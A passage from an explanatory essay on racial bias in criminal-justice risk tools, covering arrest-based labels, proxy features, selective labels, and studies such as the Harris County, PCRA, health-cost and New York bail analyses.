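| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

White offenders had the higher arrest rate for all five offences. The difference was small for murder and rape and large for robbery and assault.

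Geography explains much of the gap in arrest rates between Black and white offenders. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the recorded offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, they made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, Black and white offenders had similar arrest rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide rate for Black offenders. Detroit had the same effect in Michigan. Across the 16 states, the average gap within a state was 6 percentage points for simple assault, less than half the overall gap.

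After adjusting for the victim, the circumstances and the police agency, Fogliato and colleagues estimated that white offenders had 27% higher odds of arrest for robbery but only 3% to 4% higher odds for assault, with no statistically significant difference for rape or murder. They warn against reading these figures as the effect of race, because the estimates changed with the mix of cases. White offenders were typically more likely to be arrested when the victim was white, but this difference shrank or reversed when the victim was Black.

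Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in areas with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into investigating less serious violence when the victims are Black, or residents who distrust the police after years of heavy-handed treatment may be less willing to help them. The data can't distinguish between the two. Under either explanation, the lower arrest rate doesn't benefit Black communities, because most of the victims in these cases were Black too.

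By contrast, Brendan Lantz and Marin Wenger found that when a Black and a white person committed a crime together, the Black partner was more likely to be arrested. Comparing partners in the same crime holds the place, the victim and the police agency constant. In later papers, Fogliato and colleagues describe the difference as slight, while Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe it as more than twofold.

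The defence is therefore partly right. The incident reports give no sign that arrests for violent crime generally overstate offending by Black people, as drug arrests do. But they cover only crimes that police know about, and in 2019 victims reported about two in five violent incidents to police. Reporting rates are generally higher when the victim is Black, which may offset the lower arrest rates and help explain why arrests and victim surveys roughly agree.

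Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the data do not show Black people committing more violent crime once researchers control for factors such as poverty and neighbourhood crime. This claim is compatible with the victim surveys, because poverty and neighbourhood conditions may produce the difference in overall rates.

The weaker part of the defence is its inference from "similar on average" to "unbiased". Suppose 30% of the people released in each of Nashville and Memphis go on to commit a simple assault. At the recorded arrest rates, 16% would be arrested for it in Nashville and 8% in Memphis. A statewide tool that could tell the cities apart would then rate people in Memphis as half as risky as those in Nashville, understating the risk of a mostly Black group. The same problem arises when arrest rates differ between types of crime. Fogliato and colleagues warn that because few rapes lead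 to arrest, a tool trained on arrests for violent crime may underestimate the danger from sex offenders.

Violent arrests are rare, so developers who predict only those have fewer positive cases to train on. Many choose "any arrest" instead because it gives them more data. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai point out that a model trained on this broader label can give a high score to someone who is likely to be caught with drugs but unlikely to hurt anyone.

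### Estimating the missing offences in Harris County

Zilka and colleagues tried to measure how much unequal arrest rates affect risk scores. They sampled 10,000 people from Harris County, Texas, court records for 1992 to 2012 and calculated four scores for each: the PSA's scales for any new arrest and for a violent one, Virginia's pretrial tool, and a British reconviction scale called OGRS3.

Researchers first compared Black and white people of the same sex and similar age with similar arrest records. Their scores differed little, as expected from tools that rely mainly on age and criminal record. But if an offence is more likely to lead to arrest in one group than in the other, two people with equal arrest records have probably not committed the same number of offences. If 10% of offences lead to arrest, two arrests suggest 20 offences, while at 5% they suggest 40.

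The researchers therefore used two national surveys to estimate the share of offences that lead to arrest, by race, sex and age. In one survey, people report their own drug use, drug selling and drink-driving. In the other, victims report thefts and violence. The researchers divided recorded arrests by these rates to estimate total offences. They then distributed the offences that had not led to arrest at random among people of the same race, sex and age group, giving more to those with more arrests for that type of crime. They compared Black and white people again, this time matching them on estimated offences.

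| Tool | Black–white gap, matched on arrests | Black–white gap, matched on estimated offences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PSA, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| PSA, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| OGRS3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia pretrial tool | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The gaps are in percentage points of each tool's range, and Black people had the higher scores throughout. On the PSA's six-point scale for any new arrest, 7.1 percentage points is about a third of a step. That would not change most people's category, but it could for those near a threshold. Zilka and colleagues suspect that the gap is larger on this scale than on the PSA's violence scale mainly because of drug and drink-driving arrests. This explanation fits the evidence on how d varies by offence.

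These are estimates of a possible effect, since the offence histories are partly simulated. The researchers applied national arrest rates to a single county and had to assume how unrecorded offences were spread among people with different arrest records, because no data were available. The gap between Black and white people persisted when they varied these assumptions. The estimates for Hispanic people were below one point and much less stable, partly because the victim survey included too few cases to calculate separate arrest rates for them. The method matches people on past offences, so it shows how unequal arrest records affect scores but doesn't directly measure how far the scores misstate the chance of a future offence.

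### Convictions as an alternative label

Some developers predict new convictions instead of new arrests, a change planned for the US federal prison tool PATTERN. A conviction requires a guilty plea or a finding of guilt, so using convictions excludes many arrests that were mistaken or based on weak evidence. Conviction records still omit offenders whom police never caught.

A model trained on convictions instead of arrests learns c × d × r, where c is the chance that an offender's arrest ends in conviction. Suppose c is 60% in both groups of the opening example. The predictions fall from 15% and 9% to 9% and 5.4%, but group A still scores 1.7 times as high as group B. This ratio shrinks only if arrests in group A lead to conviction less often than arrests in group B. The scores would be equal if group A's conviction rate were three-fifths of group B's. If courts convict group A more readily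 on the same evidence, the ratio grows.

The available evidence doesn't settle which of these happens. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that Black people are arrested for violent crime at a much higher rate than white people but convicted at a lower one, which would favour the conviction label, but their figures don't establish this. They compare 2015 FBI arrest data with a finding that Black people made up 39% of those convicted of violent felonies in state courts in 2006, which doesn't show how often arrests led to conviction. Zilka and colleagues think racial disparities probably also affect whether an arrest leads to conviction. OGRS3, which predicts reconviction, had the smallest gaps in their study, but it also uses different features and weights from the other tools, so the label may not be the reason.

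### A case where researchers could check the label

In health care, researchers have been able to compare a proxy label with a measure much closer to the true outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that US health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help is meant for people with complex health needs, but the tool predicts how much a patient's care will cost.

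The researchers had the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The tool had little racial bias in predicting cost, the label it was trained on. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But the scores were heavily biased as a measure of illness. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more anaemia than white patients with the same score.

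Spending per unit of illness plays the same role here as d does for arrests. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to getting care, distrust and doctors' treatment of Black patients may all contribute. Black patients in the sample were sicker, so their average cost was still higher than white patients', and a simple comparison of costs would not have revealed the problem.

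Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This assumes that the hospital can observe illness directly. To find out what a real model could do, they trained three new ones on the same features, excluding race, and changed only the label:

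| Label | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in top 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The illness model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, so whether the change made the tool less accurate depends on the outcome used to measure accuracy.

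Human review did little to correct the original scores. Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions, and 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked patients at random within each score level. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

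Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure of illness, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may go undiagnosed. If that happens more often to Black patients, the study understates the bias. Blood tests and blood pressure readings are a partial check because they depend less on a doctor's judgement.

Developers may be able to detect such a label early. A later paper, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, tests a method called AEquity on the same problem. With a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, AEquity could identify which of the three labels produced the least bias. But it can only compare labels that someone has already recorded.

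Criminal justice has no equivalent of a blood test to show whether someone has offended. Victim surveys and anonymous self-reports can estimate d for a group, but they can't show which people in a court's files offended without being caught. A few studies, including one in Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona, have asked young people about their own offences over several years. Fogliato and colleagues caution against assuming that the results apply to older people or other places.

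### Prediction as a mirror

Mayson argues that racial disparities would remain in predictions even with a perfect label, because all prediction assumes that the future will resemble the past unless something intervenes. If an event happened more often to Black people in the past, an accurate model will predict it more often for Black people in the future. She compares an algorithm to a clear mirror of the past, and a judge relying on experience to a cloudy one.

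Mayson gives two reasons why the past data may differ by race. If unequal policing has distorted the records, developers should find a label that more fairly represents the crime they want to predict. If none exists, she argues, the state has no basis for predicting that crime, and shouldn't predict "any arrest" just because it is easier to measure. If the records are accurate and offending really differs, no change to the model can remove the difference. She takes no position on which explanation fits the gap in violent arrests.

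If the difference is real, she opposes adjusting the predictions to make them equal. She cites a study in which the statistician Richard Berk altered juvenile justice data so that a model would predict violent rearrest equally often for Black and white juveniles. The model then missed 92% of the violent rearrests of white juveniles and 98% of those of Black juveniles. She argues that Black victims would suffer more of the harm from those misses because most violence occurs within racial groups.

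Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that models amplify past bias as well as reflect it. Using methods designed to isolate the effect of race, they estimate that a standard model trained on the COMPAS data increased the racial bias in those data by 10.7 percentage points, or about a fifth. An earlier study that Khern-am-nuai co-wrote found an increase of over 13% for mortgage approvals.

This can happen when a tool makes yes-or-no predictions. If 55% of one group and 45% of another have a new arrest, a model that knows only group membership makes the fewest errors by flagging everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. A 10-point difference in arrest rates becomes a 100-point difference in flag rates. This is a serious objection to tools that reduce risk to a flag. It is a weaker objection to Mayson's argument about prediction itself, because a tool that reported the two probabilities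 would show the original 10-point difference.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also disagree with Mayson about distorted records. They think that constraining a model to treat groups more equally can bring its predictions closer to actual offending. Mayson answers that without knowing offending rates, such an adjustment only replaces the recorded pattern with one that people prefer. Either can be right, depending on those rates. In the opening example, equal predictions are correct because both groups offend at 30%. But if group B offended at 50%, with the same chances of arrest as before, both groups would have an arrest rate of 15%, and equal predictions would hide a real difference. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say that reliable data on who commits crimes don't exist, so they can't show that a particular constraint moves the predictions toward the truth.

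In the health study's sample, Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions and white patients 1.2. A model trained on illness projects that inequality into the future, as Mayson says it must, but the result is more help for Black patients. Mayson proposes a similar approach for criminal justice, in which agencies would respond to high risk with support services instead of detention wherever possible.

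The mirror metaphor also leaves out what happens after the prediction. Predictions can change where police look, which changes the records that later models learn from. This is known as a feedback loop. Judges can also respond differently to the same scores. Mayson cites Megan Stevenson's research on Kentucky's introduction of pretrial risk assessment. Judges in rural, mostly white counties responded differently from judges in urban counties with more Black residents, and the new process mainly benefited white defendants. Mayson suggests that these differences in judges' responses may be the most important source of disparity in actual outcomes.

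## How race enters through criminal history and neighbourhood

Like most risk tools, the PSA and COMPAS do not use race as a feature. A model's scores can still differ by race if its other features differ between racial groups. Such a feature is called a proxy for race, or proxy feature, which is different from a proxy label.

Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that nearly every variable in common use correlates at least partly with race or another protected trait, so a developer who removed all these proxies would have little left to predict with. A rule that omits race can also be intended to discriminate. Until the 1960s, American officials used literacy tests, which did not mention race, to keep Black citizens from voting. In criminal justice, the debate over proxies is mostly about criminal history and neighbourhood.

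### Equal conduct and unequal records

Suppose two people have each committed 20 offences. One lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood where 30% of offences lead to an arrest, and the other lives in a neighbourhood where 10% do. The first person has six arrests and the second has two. A tool that counts arrests rates the first person as riskier, even without data on race or address. If most people in the first neighbourhood are Black and most in the second are white, the tool will give Black people higher scores on average, even though both groups offend at the same rate.

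*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites two studies that measured conduct without relying on police files. In Seattle, researchers used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. They found that the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. The other study used the movement of mobile phones to measure speeding, and found that ticketing varied between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for how much people sped.

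Suppose two people, one from each neighbourhood, each have three arrests. Suppose also that residents of both areas commit 20 offences on average, and that people's conduct tends to move halfway back to that average over time.

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past arrests | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of arrest per offence | 30% | 10% |
| Past offences | 10 | 30 |
| Expected future offences | 15 | 25 |
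| Expected future arrests | 4.5 | 2.5 |

Suppose one person will be arrested more often than another but will commit fewer offences. A model trained on arrests gives them the same risk score if it doesn't use their neighbourhoods. Adding neighbourhood improves the model's predictions of arrests, but the model then wrongly ranks the first person as the greater risk. The equal scores were also wrong, but less so.

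### When more information makes predictions worse

Many developers take what Zanger-Tishler and colleagues call a "kitchen sink" approach and include every feature they have. They expect useful features to improve the predictions and useless ones to do no harm. To show how this can fail, the researchers built a small model with five variables, each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Z is how heavily police patrol a person's neighbourhood, B₀ and B₁ are past and future criminal behaviour, and A₀ and A₁ are past and future arrests. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues set out the equations in a 2023 preprint:

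B₀ = βZ + noise

B₁ = βZ + noise

A₀ = αZ + γB₀ + noise

A₁ = αZ + γB₁ + noise

Arrests depend on both behaviour and neighbourhood. The noise terms for past and future behaviour have covariance δ, so people who offended more in the past tend to offend more in the future. The researchers set α, γ and δ to 0.4 and varied β, the effect of neighbourhood on behaviour.

They then trained two models to predict future arrests, a simple one that used only past arrests and a complex one that also used neighbourhood. The complex model predicted arrests better whatever the value of β, but the simple model predicted behaviour better when β was small.

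This happens because past arrests depend on both offending and policing. Among people with the same number of past arrests, those in heavily policed areas must on average have offended less, and so will probably offend less in future. When β is zero, the equations imply that, among people with equal past arrests, one standard deviation more policing goes with 0.37 standard deviations more future arrests but 0.08 standard deviations less future offending.

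The theorem generalises this result. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy label, X the features already in the model and Z the feature under consideration. The simple prediction is S = E[Y′ | X], the average of the proxy label among people with the same X. The complex prediction is C = E[Y′ | X, Z]. Their average squared errors on the true outcome differ by

E[(C − Y)²] − E[(S − Y)²] = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2E[Cov(C, Y | X)]

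The first two terms on the right measure how much Z helps to predict the proxy label, and their difference is never negative. If the complex prediction and the true outcome tend to move in opposite directions among people with the same X, the last term adds to the total, so the complex model has the larger error.

A simpler rule follows for a single feature Z that enters the prediction with a constant weight. Model builders should drop Z if E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] and E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)] have opposite signs, meaning that, given the other features, Z correlates with the proxy label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. They should also drop it if it helps to predict the proxy label but has no correlation with the true outcome.

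A feature can make predictions of behaviour worse even when it is positively correlated with behaviour, given the other features. In the five-variable model, the correlation between neighbourhood and future behaviour, given past arrests, becomes positive once β passes about 0.09. But according to the equations, the simple model predicts behaviour better until β reaches about 0.38, because the complex model weights neighbourhood to predict arrests, and that weight is too large for predicting behaviour.

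The kitchen-sink approach of using every available feature works when the proxy label differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to the features. Otherwise, developers face a practical problem because they can calculate a feature's correlation with arrests from their own files, but usually have to make an assumption about its correlation with offending.

### The test on felony cases

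Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied the idea to 25,918 felony cases from a large US county between 2013 and 2019, all involving people recorded as Black or non-Hispanic white. Both models predicted rearrest from a person's age and number of past arrests, and the complex model also used whether the arrest took place in a police district with disproportionately many arrests.

The features and rearrests were real, but the true outcomes were simulated, because no file recorded who went on to offend. The researchers assumed that each person's chance of offending was

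logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρ × high-policing area)

where logit⁻¹ converts any number into a probability and the last variable is 1 in a high-policing area and 0 elsewhere. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the chance is 43% outside a high-policing area. If ρ is −0.5, it is 31% inside one.

The simple model had the higher AUC for simulated offending when ρ was negative, and the complex model did when ρ was sufficiently positive. The test therefore shows which assumption about crime would justify including location and which would justify leaving it out, but it can't settle which the county should do. Someone who believes that heavily policed districts also have much more crime could reasonably choose a positive ρ.

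The simulation also provides little evidence about criminal history, because its weights for age and past arrests came from a regression that predicted actual rearrests. Using those weights amounts to assuming that past arrests predict offending about as well as they predict arrest.

A second test used a measure much closer to the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues returned to the health data in which cost had served as a proxy for illness, using a synthetic version released to protect patients' privacy. They trained one model to predict cost from 150 features and another to predict it from 128, leaving out past costs, race, sex and age. For every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year, and more Black patients. The test can't isolate how much of the gain in accuracy came from leaving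 out race.

Many criminal risk tools already omit location. Criminal history is harder to omit, because past arrests probably correlate with future offending and not only with future arrests, even if policing has distorted arrest records. If so, the rule would not require developers to remove past arrests.

### How much of the score gap comes from criminal history

Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, examined the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which US probation officers use to decide how closely to supervise people and which services to offer them. Lowenkamp worked for the federal courts office that developed the PCRA. The tool adds up 15 items for a maximum of 18 points, nine of them for criminal history. In the earlier example, the person with six arrests would get two points for prior arrests, and the person with two would get one.

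The researchers started with 48,475 eligible people assessed between 2010 and 2013. They matched Black and white people on age, sex and type of offence, which left 33,074 people, half of them Black. They followed everyone for at least a year, and for nearly three years on average.

| Part of the score | Black average | White average | Share of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal history | 4.74 | 4.00 | 66% |
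| Employment and education | 1.15 | 0.84 | 28% |
| Social networks | 1.12 | 1.05 | 6% |
| Attitudes | 0.13 | 0.10 | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 0.22 | 0.25 | −3% |
| Total | 7.37 | 6.23 | 100% |

Criminal history accounted for two-thirds of the 1.1-point gap, and the number of prior arrests contributed more than any other criminal history item. In the unmatched sample, the gap was 1.9 points and criminal history accounted for 73% of it. Black people in that sample were younger on average, and the PCRA counts youth as part of criminal history.

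People with equal scores had similar rates of rearrest:

| PCRA level | Any arrest, Black | Any arrest, white | Violent arrest, Black | Violent arrest, white |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 12% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Low/moderate | 30% | 27% | 8% | 7% |
| Moderate | 49% | 48% | 16% | 14% |
| High | 62% | 66% | 23% | 19% |

Knowing someone's race as well as their score did not significantly improve predictions of whether they would be arrested at all. But white people had about 17% lower odds of a violent arrest than Black people with the same score, so the tool modestly overstated white people's risk of violent arrest relative to Black people's.

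### Is the gap itself evidence of bias?

Skeem and Lowenkamp assess bias in the PCRA with a test for differential prediction, which the tool largely passed. They do not treat the difference in average scores as proof of bias, because an accurate tool would reflect any real difference in risk between the groups. They compare the tool to a bathroom scale, which shows a lower average weight for women than for men even when it is accurate.

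This reasoning about the gap is sound, but the scale analogy holds only if the tool measures the right thing. Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent (2024) note in *Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments* that an unbiased tool will show a gap if one group is more likely to reoffend, or more likely to be caught. Testing the tool against arrest records can't distinguish between these explanations.

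Skeem and Lowenkamp anticipated the objection that their results are just "bias predicting bias". They chose violent arrests as their main outcome because police have less discretion over them. They also argued that criminal history predicted violent arrest about equally well for both races, and that the other parts of the score improved on the prediction from criminal history alone. They added that similar tools have been found to predict offending reported by the people themselves or by others.

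The first reply is weak because inflated criminal histories can still match inflated arrests. The second shows that the tool does more than count past arrests, but unemployment may also be more common in heavily policed areas. The third is the strongest because it relies on evidence from outside police files. That evidence makes it hard to argue that risk scores measure only policing, but doesn't establish that a given PCRA score means the same chance of offending for both races.

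The law professor Bernard Harcourt argues that criminal history has become a proxy for race. Skeem and Lowenkamp reject the term because they define a proxy strictly: criminal history would be one only if race alone gave the best prediction. Criminal history had a correlation of 0.21 with violent arrest, compared with only 0.05 for race. They conclude that criminal history is a mediator, meaning a variable that links race to later arrests, and estimate that it accounts for 76% of the association. But a mediator can also transmit the effects of unequal policing, if race affects how often police arrest someone and those arrests raise the person's score. The finding therefore shows that criminal history is more than a substitute for race, but does not answer Harcourt's underlying concern.

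Critics also disagree about which features to remove. Harcourt objects to criminal history, while another law professor, Sonja Starr, accepts it and objects to employment, education and marital history, which have no bearing on how blameworthy someone is. For the PCRA, following Starr would remove less than a third of the racial gap, because the part of the score that covers marriage adds little to it. Skeem and Lowenkamp warn that a tool that used only criminal history could predict less well and increase racial disparities, since broader sets of features tend to correlate less with race. Jabri describes the opposite danger, that a feature may improve a tool's predictions only slightly while doing great harm to a disadvantaged group.

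Whether a real gap in scores produces a gap in punishment depends on how officials use the scores and how they made decisions before they had them. Lawson and colleagues reviewed 21 articles on the effects of risk tools on legal decisions. Ten found that the tools did not create or worsen racial disparities, eight found that they reduced them, and three found harm. The reviewers rated only one of those three as strong, but they also considered the quality of the research low overall. Most of it concerned decisions before trial.

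### The argument over leaving race out

If other features carry information about race, leaving race out may not protect anyone, and it can make predictions worse for the group it was meant to help. The best-known example concerns sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that COMPAS, which ignored sex, rated women in Broward County about two points too high relative to men across the range of scores. Among people rated high risk, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years, according to ProPublica figures quoted in Downey's *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025).

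Women tend to reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a formula that ignores sex overstates their risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a county could take sex into account and detain fewer people, particularly women, without reducing public safety. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women. In *Loomis*, the state's Supreme Court accepted the use of gender because it made the scores more accurate.

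The same problem can arise with race if a feature means different things in different groups. The PCRA, for example, counts being unmarried as a sign of weak social ties. Skeem and Lowenkamp suggest that this may be a poorer sign for Black people, who are more often unmarried. The social network items did predict rearrest less well for Black people (AUC 0.58) than for white people (AUC 0.61).

Whether including race would help depends on the label. Suppose that heavier policing has inflated Black people's records, so that three past arrests indicate a 30% chance of a new offence for a Black person and 40% for a white person. Suppose also that equal numbers of Black and white people have three past arrests, and that police arrest 60% of the Black people who reoffend and 30% of the white people who do.

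| | Black people | White people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True chance of a new offence | 30% | 40% |
| Trained on offences, without race | 35% | 35% |
| Trained on offences, with race | 30% | 40% |
| Trained on arrests, without race | 15% | 15% |
| Trained on arrests, with race | 18% | 12% |

If the label is accurate, leaving race out of the model overstates Black people's risk, and including it corrects the error. But if the label is arrest, including race makes the model rank Black people as higher risk when they are lower risk. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' rule leads to the same conclusion, because race correlates with arrests and offences in opposite directions among people with the same record. Corbett-Davies and Goel likewise recommend separate models for each group only where the labels are accurate.

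Chouldechova notes that early tests of COMPAS and the PCRA found differential prediction by gender but not by race. Where racial differences did appear, Black people generally had slightly more arrests than white people with the same score. Adding race to a model trained on those arrests would therefore tend to raise Black people's scores. That might be right, but only if arrests measured offending equally well in both groups. The argument for including sex also assumes that police are equally likely to catch men and women who offend.

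A more flexible approach is to let the model use race to decide how much weight to give other features, so that being unmarried, for instance, could count for less in one group than in another. Skeem and Lowenkamp are among the researchers who have suggested this. In *Using Algorithms to Address Trade-Offs Inherent in Predicting Recidivism*, a later study of 67,784 people assessed with the PCRA, they argue that conflicts between kinds of fairness arise whether a person or an algorithm makes the prediction. These weights still depend on the label, because the model learns them from recorded arrests.

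Some objections to using race as an input would remain even with a perfect label. Two people with identical records could receive different scores, and perhaps different sentences, because of their race. Eric Holder, then US attorney general, said in 2014 that sentences should not depend on "unchangeable factors that a person cannot control". That principle would also rule out sex and age, and most risk tools use age. American law treats government decisions based explicitly on race as suspect, whatever their effect on accuracy.

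Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that such rules should be judged by their consequences. In a 2023 version of their paper, written with three co-authors, they argue that formal limits on the influence of race typically lead to worse results than policies designed directly around the desired outcomes. Their example is college admissions, where such limits could produce a class that is less diverse and less well prepared. Extending this argument to criminal justice requires measuring the desired outcome, and arrest records are a doubtful measure of public safety.

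Corbett-Davies and Goel also point out a tension between two common demands on developers, to train on representative data and to leave race out. If race adds nothing to a prediction once the other features are known, a model trained on enough white men would work for everyone. Representative data often matter most when race does add information, but then a model without race can't make full use of the data.

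## Police and court decisions that determine what data exist

Pretrial models can learn only from the defendants whom judges release, a problem known as selective labels. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues pointed out in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) that this also makes the models hard to test, because the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample. Police create a similar gap in crime data, because officers can discover offences only in the places they patrol.

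Money also affects who appears in pretrial data. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how someone who can't pay the bail a judge sets may stay in jail. Who is released therefore depends on people's savings as well as on judges' views of their risk. People who pay have a financial reason to return to court, so their behaviour may not show what they would have done if released without bail.

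### How unequal release distorts scores

Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black defendants have identical files. Half of each group have a relative who will help them get to court. The judge learns this at the hearing, but it isn't in the file. If released, 20% of those with help and 60% of those without it would miss court or get arrested, which researchers call pretrial misconduct. The true rate of misconduct is therefore 40% in both groups.

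Judges release 800 of the white defendants and 600 of the Black defendants. The table shows two ways they might choose the 600.

| | White defendants | Black defendants, jailed mainly for lack of help | Black defendants, jailed at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released, with help | 500 | 500 | 300 |
| Released, without help | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| Misconduct among the released | 280 | 160 | 240 |
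| Recorded rate | 35% | 27% | 40% |
| True rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A racial gap in release rates alone does not show which way a model errs, because equally harsh treatment of Black defendants can move its scores in either direction. If judges are especially strict with Black defendants who lack help, the Black defendants they release are an unusually safe group, and a model with any feature that tracks race will rate Black defendants as less risky than white ones. If judges instead jail Black defendants without regard to risk, the model will rate them as more risky.

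Testing doesn't reveal the problem, because the test cases also come from released people. The distortion arises because the judge had information that was missing from the model's data. If the file recorded who had help, the model would correctly estimate the rates of 20% and 60% in both groups.

A common correction gives extra weight to released people who resemble those in jail. This works only if everyone has some chance of release. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that this requirement often fails. For example, the law may make some defendants ineligible for bail, so nobody like them appears among the released. They propose learning from cases in which experts consistently agree. If nearly every judge would jail a certain kind of defendant, the developer assumes that such a person would have offended. That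 is reasonable if judges agree because they are right, but any prejudice they share will be built into the labels.

*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) also treats filling in missing outcomes as a matter of judgement. It describes these outcomes as indeterminate labels and notes that identifying them takes expertise in the field.

### Using lenient judges to fill the gap

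Some judges release far more people than others. If a court assigns cases to judges roughly at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, so the lenient judges' records include outcomes for people whom a stricter judge would have jailed.

Lakkaraju and colleagues used this fact in a method called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, 27 of whom commit misconduct. A stricter judge releases 70 of 100, with 18 cases of misconduct. To compare an algorithm with the stricter judge, researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 releases and have the algorithm jail the 20 it rates riskiest. If 12 of those 20 committed misconduct, 15 cases remain among the other 70. The algorithm has done better than the stricter judge at the same release rate, and the researchers did not have to guess anyone's outcome.

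Contraction can only make a lenient judge's decisions stricter, so it can't test whether the algorithm would have been right to release any of the ten people whom the lenient judge jailed. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls the method a heuristic and credits it with showing that algorithms can outperform some judges.

In 2018 many of the same researchers, led by Jon Kleinberg, compared an algorithm with judges in New York City. In their simulations, the algorithm could have reduced missed court dates by up to 25% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 42% without more missed court dates. They also found that it could make these gains while reducing racial disparities. But an algorithm that improves on judges can still treat Black and white defendants differently even when they would behave the same way.

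### Measuring discrimination in New York

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, looked for that difference. They defined discrimination as a racial gap in recommended release between people who would behave the same way if released. Their measure, Δ, averages two such gaps:

Δ = (1 − μ) × (gap among people who would not commit misconduct) + μ × (gap among people who would)

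Here μ is the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct if released. Nobody can observe whether a person in jail would have done so, but calculating Δ doesn't require knowing this for each person. The researchers needed only four unknown numbers, two for each race. These are the share of defendants who would commit misconduct, and the share who would commit misconduct and whom the algorithm would release.

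These numbers are estimates based on differences between judges. Suppose the misconduct rate among released defendants is 30% for judges who release 70% of defendants, 32% for those who release 80%, and 34% for those who release 90%. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 36%, an estimate of the misconduct rate for all defendants, including those in jail.

The data covered 595,186 New York cases from 2008 to 2013, heard by 268 judges. The researchers trained a model, made up of many decision trees, on the released defendants' current charges and criminal history. They left out race, ethnicity and gender, and set the threshold so that the algorithm would release 73% of defendants, as the judges had. The estimates imply the following:

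| | White defendants | Black defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would commit misconduct if released | 35% | 44% |
| Recommended for release, of those who would | 65% | 49% |
| Recommended for release, of those who would not | about 85% | about 83% |

The gap averaged 7.9 percentage points across both kinds of defendant, about three-quarters of the raw gap of 10.4 points in the algorithm's recommendations. A simpler model inspired by the PSA had a gap of 6.7 points.

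About four-fifths of the 7.9 points comes from people who would commit misconduct. The algorithm would release a much larger share of the white defendants in this group than of the Black defendants. Among people who would not commit misconduct, the difference was small and not statistically significant. ProPublica's main complaint about COMPAS concerned people without a new arrest, so the New York algorithm would look much better by that standard.

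The estimates depend on two main assumptions. The first is that judges' caseloads are comparable, which is plausible because New York rotates judges through arraignment shifts and the researchers found few signs of imbalance. The second is that the trend across judges continues up to a release rate of 100%. In a longer version of the paper, three ways of drawing the trend gave similar results of 7.9 to 8.6 points. The method does not require judges to agree on which defendants are riskiest.

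Whether the gap counts as "discrimination" depends on how one resolves the dispute over COMPAS. The groups' estimated misconduct rates differ by nine percentage points, so an imperfect algorithm cannot satisfy every measure of fairness. Among people with the same recommendation, white defendants tended to have less misconduct than Black defendants, so Northpointe's test would not show bias against Black defendants. Misconduct also includes any new arrest, so if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the nine-point difference comes from policing, and comparing judges cannot remove it.

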